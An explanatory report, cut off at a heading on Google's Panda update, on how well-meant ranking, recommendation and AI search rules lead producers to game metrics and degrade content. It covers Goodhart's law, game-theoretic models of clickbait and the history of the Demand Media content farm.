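# How well-intentioned ranking, recommendation and AI products degrade the information around them

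## What does it mean for a product to degrade the information around it?

People find much of what they read and watch online through products that choose it for them. Search engines rank web pages, video apps and social feeds recommend posts, widgets below news articles suggest more articles, and chatbots answer questions using pages they retrieve. The companies behind these products make little of the content themselves. Most of it comes from newspapers, video makers, shop owners and cooking bloggers. In this report, a producer is anyone who makes content that such a product ranks, recommends, pays for or cites.

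When a product picks a producer's content, the producer gets an audience and often money, so producers watch what it picks and adjust. This is often harmless, as when a site owner gives a page a clear title so that searchers can find it. But some products designed to help people find better content have led producers to make worse content. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page promised "much more satisfying search results" than other search engines gave. About a decade later, businesses called content farms were writing cheap pages in bulk to match what ranking systems rewarded and attract search traffic.

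### How a scoring rule changes what it scores

Suppose a company builds a search engine for recipes. It asks a few hundred home cooks to compare pages, and they find the longer ones more complete because they give the oven temperature, the substitutions, and what the batter should look like. The company can't have testers compare every page, so it uses length as a stand-in for their judgment and ranks longer pages higher. Nobody involved wants bad recipes, but writers pad their pages to rank higher, and a year later the typical pancake recipe opens with 900 words about the writer's grandmother.

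That took four steps:

1. The product adopts a scoring rule for a benign aim. A scoring rule is the measure by which a product decides what to show, cite or pay for. In this case it is length, and the aim is completeness.
2. Producers learn what the rule rewards.
3. They change what they make. Some new producers enter because the rule suits them, and some old ones give up. The whole of this change, in what producers make, how much they make and who keeps producing, is the supply response.
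4. The product selects from the changed supply. The rule is the same as on launch day, but a long page no longer indicates what it indicated when the testers looked.

Producers can adapt to a rule that a company has never published, or even one that doesn't exist. In August 2022 Google (2022) published a list of warning signs for website owners, which included writing to a particular word count because they had heard that Google preferred one. It added, "No, we don't". That December the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, in *Google Looking At Upper Limit Of Word Count?* (2022), reported a remark by Google's John Mueller that when word count came up inside the company it was always as an upper limit. Producers may therefore have padded some real recipe pages to satisfy a rule they wrongly believed existed, though longer pages might still do better for some other reason, such as containing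 more of the words people search for. Either way, producers reshape their sites around their best guess. Longreads' *The Perfect Webpage* (2024) summarises a feature in which Mia Sato of The Verge built an imaginary website about pet lizards to show how far site owners had remade the web to suit Google.

Other producers have nothing in particular to express and design their work around the ranking rule. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes such producers on video platforms that test each new video on a small audience before recommending it widely. They study what the trial measures and focus their effort on the cover image and the first three seconds. In the paper's toy model, if the volume of new videos triples and the added videos are all mass-produced and barely pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool. Because the model assumes that every added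 video passes, the figure illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for a real platform.

Creators can also respond to an algorithm by putting in less effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers an algorithm that shows each viewer only content from her favourite category, whatever its quality. Creators then gain nothing from working harder, and in the model quality collapses. Adding a minimum quality standard restores only part of the effort, because able creators do just enough to pass and less able ones drop out.

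Padding a recipe is a form of gaming, which is effort that raises a piece of content's score while leaving it no more useful, or making it less useful. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models each piece of content as having some amount of quality and some amount of gaming tricks. Users like quality, which takes a lot of effort to produce, and dislike the tricks. Both raise engagement, the measure the platform ranks by, but tricks raise it with less effort. A page can have plenty of both, so an excellent recipe may sit under a great deal of padding. In the paper's model, gaming always harms the user. The wider definition used here also includes effort that is merely wasted, such as adding a block of keywords that nobody reads to the foot of a page.

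A cook who stops padding recipes loses readers to cooks who still pad. Suppose two cooks have equally good pancake recipes and 100 readers a day between them. If one page is longer, it gets 80 readers and the shorter one gets 20; pages of equal length get 50 each. Suppose also that the effort of padding cancels out the benefit of 10 readers. If neither cook pads, each nets 50. If only one pads, that cook nets 70 and the other nets 20. If both pad, each nets 40. Each cook does better by padding whatever the other does, so both pad. They end up worse off than if neither had, and readers have to scroll through longer pages. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no producer can do better by changing only its own content.

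### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, recounts what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found after the British government set a four-hour limit for emergency departments. Hospitals drafted in extra staff for the weeks when officials were measuring, kept patients waiting in ambulances until they could meet the limit, and put trolleys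 in hallways and called them beds.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, and the recipe search could suffer from all of them. If a page's length equals its true completeness plus some random error, the longest page is probably a little less complete than its length suggests, even if no cook has ever heard of the search engine (the "regressional" effect). The link between length and completeness may hold from 300 to 1,000 words and fail at 5,000 (the "extremal" effect). The company might break the link itself, for instance by automatically adding stock text to short pages (the "causal" effect). Or people might act on the measure to serve their own goals, as a cook does by padding a page. The paper calls this "adversarial", though the cook need not bear the search engine any ill will. Only this last mechanism is a supply response,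 and it is the hardest to foresee because the padded pages don't exist until after launch. A careful developer can discover the random error and the failure at 5,000 words by studying existing pages.

### What can get worse

"Degradation" can mean that more bad items exist, that people see more of them, that good producers leave, or that readers have to work harder to find what they want. A product can cause any one of these without the others, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

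The quality of the pages that exist can differ from the quality of the pages people see. Half of all recipe pages might be padded without readers noticing, if the ranking kept those pages low. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured the two separately. They started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added machine-written pages one at a time, until these made up 67% of the pool. Competent articles that a model had compiled from the originals took about 80% of the top ten results, under both a standard keyword-matching formula (BM25) and a ranker built on a language model. Pages with deliberate errors, added in the same proportion, took about 19% of the top ten under the keyword formula and about 0.1% under the language model.

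The experiment also shows why "bad" needs a definition. The competent machine-written pages were correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the real pages, and the accuracy of answers drawn from the results barely changed. But the variety of sources fell. A count of machine-written pages therefore doesn't show by itself that information has degraded.

The departure of good producers is harder to observe because it leaves fewer pages to count. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models it for search engines that answer questions directly and so send fewer visitors to their sources. A publisher of quality θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns r(1 − e)θ if it lets the engine read its pages, where r is what full search traffic pays per unit of quality and e is the share of the value that the engine keeps. If it blocks the engine, it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is what subscriptions, licences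 or a direct audience pay per unit of quality and κ is a fixed cost of opting out. With illustrative values of r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, no publisher leaves until the engine keeps more than 60% of the value. When it keeps 80%, publishers with quality above 0.5 leave and those below stay. The best leave first because their outside income rises with quality, while the cost of opting out does not.

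That depends on the site having outside income, which a superb pancake blog may not have. Peyronnet cites measurements showing that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems, compared with about 10% of the top million. This is consistent with the argument, although popular sites aren't necessarily good ones. Some large publishers are talking about blocking crawlers entirely. The Ringer (2026) reports that Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., said this was "100% on the table", and that the recipe blog Inspired Taste complained that Google's business model amounts to a hostage situation. So far these are only threats, and readers can still go directly to a site that blocks crawlers.

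Readers may also have to work harder to find what they need. In Griffith Review's *Consuming content*, a writer looking for a recipe for Kaiserschmarrn, an Austrian pancake, scrolls past photo collages, "pro tips" and an embedded video, and has lost the appetite for it by the time the recipe appears. An anecdote can't establish how common this is, and a company can't reliably measure it from usage figures alone. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, which would have looked like success on a dashboard. The figures rose because people were searching again after a failed first attempt, and clicking on advertisements because the ordinary results were useless.

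### Compared with what?

These changes could follow a product's launch without being caused by it. Padded recipes might have multiplied without any recipe search, because advertisers pay for space on long pages or because generative AI made filler (often called "slop") almost free to write. Readers might see more padding because they have started searching for dishes that only padded pages cover. They might spend longer per recipe because they now cook from phones. Producers also leave for many reasons. A Columbia Journalism Review article on the twentieth anniversary of the food blog Smitten Kitchen notes that most of the home-cooking blogs from its early days faded away years ago. Over those twenty years, Instagram and TikTok arrived, and search optimisation boomed and crashed. To blame a scoring rule, one must estimate what would have happened without it: how many padded pages cooks would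 have written, which ones readers would have seen, which producers would have left anyway and how long readers would have spent searching.

"Without it" can mean without the product or with the same product under a different rule, and the answers can differ. A recipe search full of padding may still be better than no recipe search. Before Google, according to the London Review of Books (2025), spammers had already weakened the older search engines by filling their sites with irrelevant words, often in the same colour as the background so that visitors would not see them. For a company choosing a rule, the useful comparison is usually with another rule. Immorlica and colleagues, for instance, compare ranking by engagement with recommending at random from whatever users would find acceptable, and show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off.

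The usual way of testing a product change does not provide this comparison. Bing's experiment randomly assigned users to different versions, which works well for measuring how users react to a given set of pages. But both groups search the same web, so if cooks start padding in response to a new rule, both groups see the padding and comparing them will not reveal it. A staged launch might do better. Google began its 2022 update with searches in English and planned to add other languages later, so a researcher could in principle compare producers who already faced the new rule with those who did not yet.

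### What "well-intentioned" can mean

Often the only evidence of a good intention is that the founders said so, and the company made money from what followed. Neither fact is strong evidence about their intentions, because founders have reasons to sound public-spirited and a product that helps readers will normally earn money too.

It is safer to apply "well-intentioned" to the scoring rule than to the people behind it. A rule counts as well-intentioned if its developers said when they adopted it that it was meant to benefit readers, and if it plausibly did so on the content that existed then. The recipe search's rule qualifies because testers found the longer pages more complete. It would still qualify if long pages turned out to carry more advertisements. But if the company learned that padding was wasting readers' time and kept the rule for the advertising income, the damage from then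 on would no longer be unintended.

What a company does when its readers' interest conflicts with its revenue is therefore better evidence than what it said at the start. Kohavi and colleagues recommended that Bing measure success by sessions per user rather than by queries and revenue, reasoning that satisfied people come back. That counts in Bing's favour, but less than it might seem, because they worked for Microsoft and also argued that poor results would eventually drive customers to competitors. Google is a more awkward case because its founders foresaw the conflict. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", and their company then came to live on advertising. We can conclude that their stated aim was benign and that they understood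 the conflict. We can't know their private motives, but we can study the supply response without knowing them.

Propaganda and fraud are a different subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly distinguishes actors who pollute the information environment for strategic advantage from erosion caused by pressures no single actor directs, such as a news organisation on a tight budget turning to AI to cut costs. A rough test is whether the producer would still make the content if the score brought no traffic or money. The cook would drop the story about the grandmother. A propagandist wants people to believe something, and would look for another way to reach them. The two subjects overlap, because propagandists and swindlers also want high rankings and can use whatever trick the rule rewards. Google's spam policies, for example, describe hackers who slip hidden links and text into other people's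 pages. The hackers do this for the ranking, but breaking into websites is not something the search engine's designers led ordinary site owners to do.

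## Why do producers answer a well-meant scoring rule with worse content?

The two cooks with equally good pancake recipes only had to decide whether to pad. Real producers also decide how good to make the recipe, and a rule designed to find good pages usually rewards quality as well as padding. Immorlica and colleagues show that competition under such a rule can raise quality without making readers better off.

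In the model, quality and gaming both raise the score, but gaming does so with less effort. Producers put in the effort to make their content whether or not anyone reads it. The platform then shows each reader the highest-scoring item that reader would accept. Readers accept an item if its value to them is at least zero, which is the value the model assigns to whatever else they could be doing.

### A worked example

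Suppose two food writers compete for one reader, whose visit adds 1 to the payoff of whoever gets it. Each writer chooses an amount of quality, q, which reduces their payoff by 0.5 per unit, and an amount of bait, g, which doesn't reduce it. Bait could be a headline promising the fluffiest pancakes on earth. The score is q + g, and the reader's benefit is 1 + q − g, where 1 is the benefit of a plain recipe with no effort and no bait.

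Writers add bait first, because it takes no effort. Each writer adds it until the reader is about to leave, which happens when 1 + q − g = 0, or g = q + 1. The score is then 2q + 1, so the writer with the higher quality wins, but the reader's benefit is 0 whoever wins.

The writers now compete on quality, and no fixed level of it is safe. If both chose q = 1, either could move to 1.01 and get the reader every time instead of half the time. They could go on outbidding each other up to q = 2, where the cost equals the reader's full value. At that point the loser would do better to make nothing, and the winner could then cut back. In equilibrium, each writer therefore has to be unpredictable. Suppose your rival picks q at random, evenly between 0 and 2. If you choose q, you win with probability q/2 and pay 0.5q, which is the same number. Your average profit is zero at every quality up to 2 and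 negative above it. You can't do better than pick at random from the same range, and neither can your rival. (Nobody has to toss coins for this to be realistic. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, defend the same assumption by pointing out that producers experiment from one news cycle to the next.)

The reader sees the better of two random draws between 0 and 2, which averages about 1.33. So the rule gets the reader good recipes, but they come with 2.33 units of bait, which cancels the whole benefit.

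If the platform instead picked a recipe at random, neither quality nor bait would improve a writer's chances. Both writers would publish the plain recipe, and the reader would get 1. If the platform could score quality alone, bait would be useless and the writers would compete on quality exactly as before. The reader would get 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

Now let bait cost 0.1 a unit. It is still five times cheaper per point than quality, so writers still use as much as the reader will stand:

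1. Up to g = 1, the reader tolerates bait with no quality behind it, and the writer pays 0.1g.
2. Beyond that, each further unit of bait needs a unit of quality to go with it. The writer pays 0.1g + 0.5(g − 1), which is 0.6g − 0.5. This reaches 1, the value of the reader, at g = 2.5 and q = 1.5.
3. As before, a writer's chance of winning must equal the cost at every level they might choose. The probability that a writer's quality is at most q is therefore 0.1 + 0.6q, for q between 0 and 1.5.
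4. The probability that both writers' quality is at most q is the square of that. The average of the better one is the integral of 1 − (0.1 + 0.6q)² from 0 to 1.5, which is 1.5 − 0.555, or about 0.95.

Raising the cost of bait from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers the average quality of what people read from 1.33 to 0.95. Each writer wins half the time and makes no profit, so each spends 0.5 on average, whatever bait costs. When bait is free, writers spend all of that on quality. When bait costs 0.1, they spend about 0.16 on bait and only 0.34 on quality.

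| Rule | Average quality read | Reader's average benefit | Each writer's average profit | Average engagement (q + g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality alone | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| q + g, bait free | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 3.67 |
| q + g, bait costs 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0 | 2.89 |

Scoring on q + g leaves both the reader and the writers worse off than random choice does. The recipes get better, but the added bait more than cancels the improvement. Engagement, which the platform measures, still rises.

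### How far the results generalise

Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and gaming rise together whenever gaming takes effort or money and all readers tolerate it equally. In the recipe example, bait drives readers away unless the recipe is good enough to make up for it, so the recipes with the most bait are also the best ones. When readers differ in tolerance, quality and gaming still rise together among items aimed at any one group, but not necessarily across all items.

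They also prove that, with costs and benefits this simple and identical readers, the average quality read falls steadily as the cost of gaming rises. They infer that a platform might improve what people read by publishing its scoring rule, because producers would then waste less effort working out how to game it. I would be cautious about this, because in the example, lowering the cost of bait raises quality but takes the reader's benefit from almost nothing to nothing. The result also depends on gaming costing less than quality. As the cost of bait approaches 0.5, the average quality read falls to about 0.21. Once bait costs more than quality, writers stop using it, and the reader suddenly gets the full 7/3. A platform may therefore do harm by making gaming only slightly harder, even though making it much harder does a great deal of good.

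When readers are all alike and effortless content, such as a plain recipe, is worth something to them, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random selection. If such content is worth nothing to them, they get nothing under either rule. When readers differ, the paper gives some examples where ranking by engagement is better for them than random selection and others where it is worse.

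The paper also shows that ranking by engagement can reduce engagement, a result that platforms might care about more and that the example can't show. This never happens in the linear version of the model if all readers are identical. It can happen when two producers can add bait for free and there are many groups of readers with widely different tolerance for it. Enough bait to win over the tolerant readers drives off the others, so each producer aims at one group. With N groups, a producer can hope to win only about 1/N of the audience, and so spends only about 1/N as much on quality. When the platform ranks by quality alone, producers compete for the whole audience. In one such case, the average quality of what people read is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. Engagement is also lower under engagement ranking if readers' tolerance is low enough that bait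 alone can't hold much attention. The proof requires a large number of groups, though the paper's numerical estimates suggest that two are enough.

### A test on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that quality and gaming rise together, on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. Each user answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. The researchers measured a tweet's quality by its number of "favorites" and gaming by the reader's rating, from 0 to 4, of how angry the tweet's author seemed.

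Angrier tweets tended to have more favorites. In the personalised feed, the rank correlation between anger and favorites was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.09 for political tweets and 0.05 for non-political ones. In the chronological feed, it was 0.14 for political tweets and indistinguishable from zero for non-political ones.

These correlations are weak, which the researchers suggest may be because people use the anger scale differently. A more serious problem is that favorites are themselves a form of engagement. The data fit the model, but the same correlations would appear if anger made people press the heart button on tweets that were no better than others. A stronger test would need a measure of quality that anger can't inflate, such as the tweet's accuracy.

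### Competition without bait

If nobody can use bait, competition may serve readers well. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models producers who choose only their subject. In the simplest version, where each reader cares about one subject, producers divide in proportion to the audience. If 70% of readers want pancakes and 30% want waffles, seven of ten producers cover pancakes and three cover waffles.

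But the way a platform learns can also make producers stop trying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, first released in 2023) studies two standard learning algorithms. Hedge keeps a running total of how well each producer's past content would have suited the current user, and recommends producers with higher totals more often. EXP3 does the same when the platform only gets feedback on the items it showed. In both, the learning rate, η, sets how strongly the totals affect the next recommendation. Designers usually keep it small, or shrink it over time, so that the algorithm doesn't overreact to a few unusual results.

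When the learning rate η is small, good work today hardly changes a producer's future audience. Suppose content of quality p costs p² to make, and a producer values each period's audience at 90% of the one before. Under Hedge, today's quality raises the chance of a recommendation in each later period by at most ηp. After discounting, these gains add up to at most 9ηp. Quality is worth its cost only if p² is no more than 9ηp, so p can't exceed 9η. This cap is 0.9 when η is 0.1, and 0.09 when η is 0.01. As the learning rate goes to zero, so does the producer's effort, under both Hedge and EXP3.

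Hu and colleagues warn that a faster learning rate, the obvious remedy, may leave the game with no stable outcome of the simple kind they look for. They instead propose that the platform set a minimum quality and permanently stop recommending any producer who falls below it. The minimum has to be low enough that staying is worth the effort. With two producers and the numbers above, it is about 0.67. With ten, it drops to 0.3, because each can expect only a tenth of the audience. Everyone then produces content just good enough to stay in. A more elaborate version gives each producer a separate standard, so that they specialise in different users instead of splitting one audience.

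This would be hard to apply because the punishment algorithms assume that the platform sees the true quality of every item, including those it didn't recommend. The paper leaves the more realistic case open. A platform that judged quality by clicks would end up banning producers for using too little clickbait. The algorithms seem to me less useful than the paper's diagnosis that producers won't wait if the reward for quality comes too slowly. Newcomers have a similar problem, because they must decide how much to invest before the platform knows anything about them. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) concludes that the platform should account for that decision when it designs their early exposure.

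Better matching can also reduce output. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models producers who know their subject and choose only how much to post. In the smallest case, there are two producers with equal costs and one user, who likes only the first. If the platform ignores the user's taste, each producer posts 0.25 units and the user gets the preferred one half the time. If it matches closely enough that the preferred one appears 88% of the time, each posts only about 0.1, because the preferred producer already gets most of the exposure and the other has little chance of getting it. The paper, some of whose authors work at Meta, cites field evidence that exposure affects output, including a study in which creators given extra exposure on a video platform made more videos with no loss of quality.

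Less output might improve a platform full of filler, but in other models close matching also weakens the incentive to make good content. *Digital Content Creation*, a study of platforms that share advertising revenue with creators, finds that a platform can gain by deliberately recommending imperfect matches, and that consumers and creators sometimes gain too. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the platform's best algorithm likewise shows viewers some content they would rather skip, because the exposure makes able creators work harder. The algorithm gives no exposure to creators below a certain ability.

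### Can a cleverer rule prevent it?

A company that expects gaming can try to allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change their own features at a cost. In one example, a school learns that pupils with more books at home do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

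Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to get a child in. The school can require 150, which only families who started with at least 100 can reach. It then chooses the right pupils again, though many parents have had to buy useless books. Hardt and colleagues show how to learn such rules from data when the difficulty of changing has a fairly simple structure. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how difficult it was for spammers to change and there was only a little gaming.

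Moving the bar works for sorting people, because the school only wants to know what they were like before they reacted to the rule. A search engine's readers have to read the padded page, so it matters to them whether the rule makes producers do something useful. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can do that.

In the paper's example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. Cheating and copying are therefore the quickest ways to raise each score by itself. But matching the effect of one hour of study on both scores would take forty minutes of cheating and forty minutes of copying. If the teacher weights the two scores suitably, the student's best choice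 is to spend all the time studying. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, cheating and copying could match it in a total of forty minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study at all. The paper also proves that, in general, if any such scheme can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too.

The food writers' platform fails this test. It measures only the total q + g, and bait raises that total with less effort than quality does. No formula that rewards a higher total will make a writer prefer quality to bait, and writers produce quality only because readers can leave. A second measure would help if good recipes raised both measures and each trick raised only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a restaurant site could combine reviews with visits, because an owner can fake either but a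 better restaurant improves both. Their theorem assumes that the designer knows how much each kind of effort raises each measure. It also covers one person responding to a rule, not rivals competing.

Companies often take the simpler approach of retraining the system on new data whenever behaviour changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse the results in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. Suppose viewers of a video app finish 70% of videos of a certain sort. The app promotes videos it expects people to finish, and promotion makes people more likely to finish them. For each percentage point by which the predicted completion rate exceeds 50%, the actual rate rises 0.2 points above its original 70%. When the app predicts 70%, the actual rate becomes 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and the rate becomes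 74.8%. The prediction and the actual rate converge on 75%, where retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point "performatively stable".

The app would have a smaller prediction error than at the stable point if it predicted 83%, which would push the true figure up to about 77%. It would be overconfident, but its viewers would be more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point close to the one with the smallest error if the measure of error is well behaved and people don't react too sharply to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

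People often do react sharply, but Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still settle if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In his example, a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes what it expects people to watch. If the prediction counts for twice as much as quality, plain retraining inflates the predictions without limit. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, they converge on the part of watch time due to quality.

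This is encouraging for prediction, but less so for content. The stable part is whatever affects watch time regardless of the ranking, and that may include bait. Hardt's result also allows the mix of videos to change in almost any way as the platform retrains, so the predictions can stabilize while producers replace good videos with bad ones. A recipe search engine could reach a stable point where it correctly predicts which page people will click, but every page is padded.

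Performative prediction leaves out why producers react as they do. A 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, gives this as the main difference between performative prediction and models that start from what each person wants. Simulations that include those wants suggest that they matter for ordinary tuning. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) used real ratings data to find the best value of a setting that trades one kind of prediction error against another. On one dataset, the best value was 0.8 when the content was fixed, and between 0.2 and 0.4 once simulated creators competed. A company that tuned its system on existing content would have chosen a value at least twice the best one.

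### When the assumptions fail

Unlike the food writers, who know the scoring rule exactly, real producers act on guesses about it. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators handle comments, cites earlier research in which some creators made clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts because they believed that algorithms favour provocative content. Hiding the rule doesn't stop producers from gaming it. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. Secrecy can also backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate a hidden rule from examples. In Immorlica and colleagues' summary of its result, the decision-maker is more accurate when the rule is public, because it can then predict how people will respond.

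The model also lets readers judge an item before they consume it, an acknowledged simplification. A headline shows how much bait there is, but not how good the recipe is. If a click counts as soon as it happens, readers can't punish bad content by leaving, and nothing limits the bait. If bait also costs nothing to produce, neither writer would have any reason to produce quality, and readers would be worse off than if they had read nothing. Video platforms that test new uploads on a small audience have a similar weakness because, according to *After One-Click Video*, the trial measures the "first taste" of a video and not its substance. Readers do learn from experience, and in the clickbait example from the model's paper they respond to bad content by quitting the platform. But that punishes every producer, including the good ones. I think the assumption that readers can judge content in advance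 is what makes the model too optimistic about clickbait, since its writers produce quality only because readers can see it beforehand.

Finally, the example assumes a fixed number of producers. With ten food writers instead of two, and when bait takes no effort, the average quality of what they write drops from 1 to 0.2 because more people share the same reward. But the reader sees only the winner's work, and its average quality drops much less, from 1.33 to 1.05. Zhu and colleagues show that if the total reward is limited and producers keep arriving, the average quality across all producers approaches zero.

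New producers may stop arriving when rewards go to the top-ranked items, because a newcomer with the same costs as everyone else can't make a profit while the existing producers carry on as before. In the example, a third writer who chose quality q would beat both of the others with probability (q/2)² but still pay q/2, which is a loss at every quality between 0 and 2. But a third writer who could make quality at 0.25 a unit could choose q = 2, win every time and keep 0.5. When a platform pays in proportion to quality, as Zhu and colleagues say streaming services commonly do, entry depends on the cost of making something barely better than nothing. If that cost falls, as it has with generative AI, new producers can enter even if good content is as expensive as ever.

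Zhu and colleagues propose that platforms charge an entry fee and add the money to the rewards, and they prove that this can raise quality. But their platforms reward quality directly. If the food writers' reader were worth 2 instead of 1, the average quality read would double to 2.67, but the bait would also rise and the reader's benefit would still be zero.

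## How did web search give rise to content farms, and have its corrections worked?

Google ranked pages by the links pointing to them as well as by the words on them. In the formula that Brin and Page published in 1998, every page has a score and divides 85% of it equally among the pages it links to. A page scores well if many others link to it, or if a few high-scoring ones do. This was an improvement on older search engines because getting a newspaper to link to a page is much harder than putting the word "pancake" on it 200 times.

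Links help much less with questions that few people have written about. Under the 1998 formula, a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Suppose a large how-to site has a home page with a score of 100, which links to 1,000 articles. Each article receives 0.085 from the home page and scores 0.235. That is tiny, but it beats an expert's page that nobody has linked to. If those are the only two pages about repairing a burnt carpet, the how-to site comes first, even if its author has never repaired one. (Google had added many other signals by 2010, but a site's standing still helped the pages on it.)

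Advertising made such pages profitable. Google placed ads on almost anyone's site and shared the income, which depended on how many people saw or clicked the ads. A site owner needed visitors, but not sales staff or loyal readers. Suppose a page costs $20 to commission and earns $10 per thousand visits. It breaks even after 2,000 visits, which takes 400 days if five searchers a day land on it, and any later income is profit. A careful article that cost $300 would need 30,000 visits, or more than 16 years at the same rate. Paying for the better article made sense only if it ranked higher or earned more per visitor, and often it did neither. When advertisers pay per click, a bad page may even earn more, as Bing did when a bug spoiled its search results.

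The $20 page brings in about $18 a year, so a business needs an enormous number of them. In a guide to content farms, MediaShift (2010) wrote that they all shared the premise that online content makes money only at a massive scale. About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already employed large teams to write about popular search terms.

### Demand Media

The best-known content farm was Demand Media, a company in Santa Monica, California, that owned the how-to site eHow. It started from the money and worked backwards to the article:

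1. Software collected popular search terms. Demand Media also owned eNom, which registers web addresses, and the company's stock-market filing, which Domain Incite quotes, disclosed that the addresses people looked up there helped it generate titles.
2. The software crossed those terms with the keywords that advertisers were paying for, as WNYC Studios explained when it interviewed Daniel Roth, a Wired writer who had investigated the company.
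3. The company estimated what a piece would earn before anyone wrote it. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, it also aimed for pieces distinctive enough to rank highly.
4. Two people turned the chosen keywords into a headline, at 8 cents a time, according to a summary of Roth's article in Computerwoche.
5. A freelancer took the headline and wrote the piece. For Time's *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine*, a reporter signed up and earned $15 for tips on recovering data from a hard disc, $15 for advice on burnt carpet and $7.50 for establishing whether giraffes are sacred.
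6. The company published the piece on one of its own sites, or on YouTube if it was a video, with advertisements alongside.

According to Managing Greatness' *Large-Scale Content-Creation Sites* (2010), by an employee of the rival Answers.com, a topic generally had to be one that people searched for, that advertisers bid on, and that would still be current in a few years. None of these tests concerned whether the writer knew the subject.

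Demand Media was publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day when Roth wrote about it in 2009. In the second quarter of 2010 it averaged over 5,700 a day, according to the filing figures in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. The work came from a pool of about 10,000 freelancers. The prospectus it filed on 12 January 2011, shortly before going public, valued the company at $1.24 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011). It had not yet made a profit, and in the first nine months of 2010 it lost $3 million on revenue of $179 million.

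Some of this output was probably useful. If nobody else has explained how to repair burnt carpet, a $15 page may be better than nothing. The harm is clearer where a good page already existed. Fortune (2010) repeated a complaint from the venture capitalist Bo Peabody, who had found that Google's top result for how to roast a chicken was an eHow recipe he called "absolutely useless". Bing's top result came from Epicurious, a recipe site owned by the magazine publisher Condé Nast. One search proves little about search results in general, but it shows how a cheap page could do damage by taking a place that a better page could have had.

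Google sent eHow most of its readers and paid its owner, Demand Media, for showing them advertisements. Google's advertising networks provided 58% of Demand Media's advertising revenue in the first half of 2010, up from 44% in 2009, according to Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010). Domain Name Wire, a trade site, put Google's share of the company's total revenue at 26%, which works out at about $30 million in six months, and reported that 60% of eHow's traffic came from Google. A writer at Search Engine Land had never known a publisher so dependent on search optimisation to go public (*Demand Media’s IPO*).

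According to Roth's account, quoted in Tancock (2009), executives at YouTube, which Google owns, noticed that Demand Media was uploading hundreds of videos a day, all safe for advertisers. They invited the company to share advertising revenue and encouraged it to make as many videos as it could.

None of this shows that Google ranked eHow highly to earn advertising money. Google also had a strong commercial reason to rank it lower. Fortune argued in December 2010 that bad results endangered Google's reputation, which was worth more than its income from Demand Media, and predicted that Google would not hesitate to demote the company's pages.

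### Panda

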